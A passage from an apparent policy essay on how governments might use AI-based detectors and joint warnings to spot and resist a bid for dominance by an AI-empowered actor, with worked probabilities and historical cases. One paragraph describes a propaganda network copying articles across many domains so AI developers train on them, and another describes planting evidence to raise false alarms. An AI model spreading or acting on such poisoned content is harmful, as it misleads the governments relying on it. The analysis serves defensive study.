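A second detector would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Both detectors would raise an alarm for 81 of the 100 attempts and in only about 25 of the other years, so a shared alarm would be right about 77% of the time. The coalition would miss more attempts, though, because it would now wait for both alarms. If only one detector raised an alarm, the chance of a real attempt would be about 2%.

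Members that all rely on the same AI model have only one detector. If the model misreads a shipping record as evidence of a secret data centre, five governments could receive the same false alarm and mistake it for five separate confirmations. Using two different models may not solve this if they share some weaknesses. The table assumes that the detectors catch real attempts independently but that some of their false alarms have a common cause.

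| Share of each detector's false alarms that has a common cause | Chance that an attempt is real when both raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| One fifth | 41% |
| Half | 24% |

Different AI models might make the same mistakes because developers train many of them on similar text from the internet. An actor could exploit this. Schroeder and colleagues describe a network of pro-Kremlin websites that copies its articles across hundreds of domains few people visit. The network seems to exist mainly so that AI developers will collect those articles as training data. If this tactic worked, it could mislead several governments' AI systems in the same way at once.

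A coalition would need different kinds of evidence as well as different models to get closer to independent alarms. An alarm based on chip sales and another from auditors inside a company would be much less likely to share a mistake than alarms from two models analyzing the same satellite photograph.

The 1% is only an assumption. If AI made attempts five times as common, a single alarm from the original detector would be right almost half the time. But detection could make attempts rarer. Forethought suggests that leaders might consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, and a good detector would remove some opportunities. If it deterred half of the attempts, only 8% of its alarms would be real. Members might then conclude that the detector was useless, even though it had halved the number of attempts.

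### Convincing the members

Governments can receive a correct warning and still not believe it. In the months before February 2022, American and British intelligence agencies warned allies that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Many French and German officials doubted it until shortly before the invasion. The United States had been publicly wrong in 2003, when Secretary of State Colin Powell presented evidence to the United Nations that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion of Iraq.

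AI could quickly assemble a persuasive case, but that may not help much. AI can also argue persuasively for false conclusions, so a careful government would want to check the evidence itself.

The METR study shows how hard that can be. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Readers could see METR's conclusions and where something was missing, but had to trust METR's judgement about the rest. Even METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

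On 27 November, the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic to ask about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic couldn't provide the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

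Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing the details could speed up the race that worries the committee. But a coalition doesn't need to convince the whole public. Experts from five governments could read the full evidence together in a secure room and leave without copies. Each would then know the evidence and know that the others had read it. However, a company might reasonably fear that one of the five governments would pass its secrets to a competitor, and its home government might forbid the meeting.

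Experts must also be able to compare one company's results with another's. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at the AI company Hugging Face, warns that inconsistent methods make this difficult, EconoTimes reports. She adds that repeating a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Companies guard these closely because anyone who copied them could run the model. Testing the model alone may also mislead evaluators, since the software around it can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A government that distrusted the first evaluator would therefore need a lot of cooperation from the company to get a second opinion.

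### From private briefings to a joint warning

Suppose the members have good evidence and each government's own AI analyst privately briefs its leaders. All five members may now see the danger, but none knows what the others' briefings contain. This is shared knowledge, as with the inspector's separate letters, and more accurate briefings wouldn't make it common knowledge.

Suppose two independent detectors agree, so each member thinks there is a 77% chance that the threat is real. Each briefing has an 80% chance of persuading the government that reads it to resist. If a member doesn't know which of its partners have a briefing, and guesses that each has a 40% chance of having one, it estimates a 32% chance that any given partner will resist and a 38% chance that at least two will. If it knows that all its partners have a briefing, the chance that at least two will resist is 97%.

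| What a member knows | Chance the threat is real | Chance of at least two allies if it is | Chance of gaining by resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own briefing only | 77% | 38% | 29% |
| That every member has a briefing and knows the others do | 77% | 97% | 75% |

The evidence about the actor is equally strong in both rows, but the member reaches the 60% it needs only in the second. A government could ask its AI to guess what its partners had concluded, but the answer would still be a guess, and the partners wouldn't know it.

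Governments that know they use the same AI model can predict each other's analysis more easily, which gives them the shared standards of inference that Lewis assumed. But sharing a model also makes it just as easy for them to coordinate on a mistake. It seems better to look for a threat with different models and sources, then compare the results through a shared procedure.

Members could use that procedure to produce a joint report. They would agree on the evidence, sign the conclusion and publish it at an announced time. Everyone would then see that the report was out and that the others had signed it. Partners learn more from a government's signature than from knowing it received a briefing, because a government that signs has publicly accused a powerful actor and can't easily pretend later that it saw nothing.

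Something similar happened in 2018, after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. On 15 March, the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and the United States issued a joint statement blaming Russia. On 26 March, more than 20 countries announced that they would expel a total of over 100 Russian diplomats. Because they coordinated the date, few governments had to go first. But expelling diplomats is a mild response, and Russia retaliated mainly by doing the same. Governments would hesitate more if they risked losing access to the best AI.

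A trusted publisher would have to be hard for any single coalition member to control. The proposed AI Influence Observatory could supply verified reports on manipulation, and regulators in several countries could act on the same report. The observatory would need funding and access that didn't depend on the aspiring dominant actor, but companies currently grant evaluators access voluntarily. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

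### Would awareness be enough?

Some people hope that if all governments recognised a bid for dominance, they might resist it without anyone having to enforce cooperation. Similarly, drivers mostly stop at red lights when no police are watching, because they know what the lights mean and expect others to obey them.

The comparison with drivers at a red light leaves out two important differences. Stopping is usually in a driver's own interest, because running the light on a busy road risks a crash, whereas a government that stays out while others resist may keep its trade and still benefit if they succeed. Drivers have also seen other people stop thousands of times, but a new coalition has no such record to rely on.

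Even if the danger is common knowledge, it is still stable for all five members of the earlier game to stay out, and proving the danger again wouldn't change this. They would need some reason to expect each other to act, such as public promises or a penalty for staying out.

Climate change shows that countries can publicly recognize a problem and still free ride. Governments acknowledged the problem in a United Nations treaty in 1992, and almost every country has since joined it. Emissions continued to rise for decades, partly because each country gains when others cut theirs. Free riding may be less of a problem in a small coalition where each member knows that its help is necessary, but awareness alone doesn't remove it.

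Awareness can even discourage resistance if people also learn accurately how strong the actor is. In the earlier example of a public report, hardly anyone resisted once the reported strength was above about 0.75. Early detection is therefore valuable mainly because the coalition learns of the threat while the actor is still weak enough to stop.

### When warnings backfire

#### False accusations

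With the single detector described above, about 85% of alarms would be false. A company facing sanctions over something it hadn't done would have good reason to hide more and cooperate less. A wrongly accused government might start arming itself against the coalition, and its preparations would then look like proof of the accusation.

An actor could also cause false alarms on purpose. If it planted enough misleading evidence to raise the false alarm rate from 5% to 20%, only about 4% of alarms would be real, and members would probably start ignoring them. Schroeder and colleagues see a related weakness in any warning system that relies on users' reports, because swarms could approve their own propaganda and report genuine opponents as fakes.

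These are good reasons to inspect before accusing anyone. An innocent company can clear its name by admitting inspectors, while a guilty one has more reason to refuse. Inspection works only if the inspectors can see enough to tell the two apart. Companies also have honest reasons to keep secrets, so a single refusal would be weaker evidence of guilt than a refusal to accept any trusted inspector on any terms.

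#### Provoking the actor

A warning can also push an actor to move before the coalition is ready. In late July 1991, Gorbachev privately discussed replacing several hardline officials, including the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB apparently listened in. The coup plotters acted on 19 August, the day before Gorbachev was due to sign a treaty that would have given the Soviet republics more power.

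But an actor that hurries may be weaker than it would have been later. The Soviet plotters failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, and some of their troops refused to attack the crowds that gathered around him. The coup collapsed within three days. In the five-member game, suppose each partner is 60% likely to resist. If the actor moves while three resisters can stop it, a member has an 82% chance of finding enough allies. If the actor waits until it takes all five to stop it, that chance falls to 13%.

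A coalition that is ready might therefore prefer to force an early move. Doing so would be a mistake if the coalition had nothing prepared, or if the actor hadn't yet decided to seize power and the accusation helped persuade it. A coalition can reduce the risk by preparing its response quietly before it publishes a warning. But preparations are harder to keep secret in a larger coalition, since any member could tip off the actor.

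#### Surviving the first attempt

If members act on a warning and fail, they may find it harder to try again. The actor's survival reveals its strength, as in the repeated game by Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, so the most hopeful members can no longer count on it being weak.

The regime-change game shows how much difference this can make. Suppose there are many members and resisting costs 0.6, as before. A public report puts the actor's strength at 0.5, with a typical error of about 0.22, and each member's own information has a typical error of 0.1. The first attack then brings down any actor whose strength is below about 0.18. If the actor survives, everyone knows that it is stronger than that, and nobody attacks again without new information.

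New information can make another attack possible. If better analysis cut the typical error in each member's own information to 0.02, another attack could bring down an actor with a strength of up to about 0.38. But it would also be stable for everyone to stay at home. AI could help, provided it gave members accurate new evidence and didn't just repeat the old warning.

How much members learn from a failure also depends on how many of them took part. If only one of the coalition's five members resists and fails, the others learn nothing about the actor, because they already believed that stopping it would take three. If three resist and the actor survives, everyone learns that it takes at least four. Lone resistance may therefore do less damage to later efforts than a joint attempt that falls just short.

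A joint warning that nobody acts on could damage the coalition by making it common knowledge that the members had agreed on the danger and still done nothing. Each would then have good reason to expect the same next time, even though the inaction wouldn't show that the actor was strong. To avoid this, members could collect conditional promises before publishing, as the organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" collected signatures, and issue the warning only once enough governments had promised to act on it. If too few promised, the coalition could keep gathering evidence without having publicly failed, though the actor might grow stronger in the meantime.
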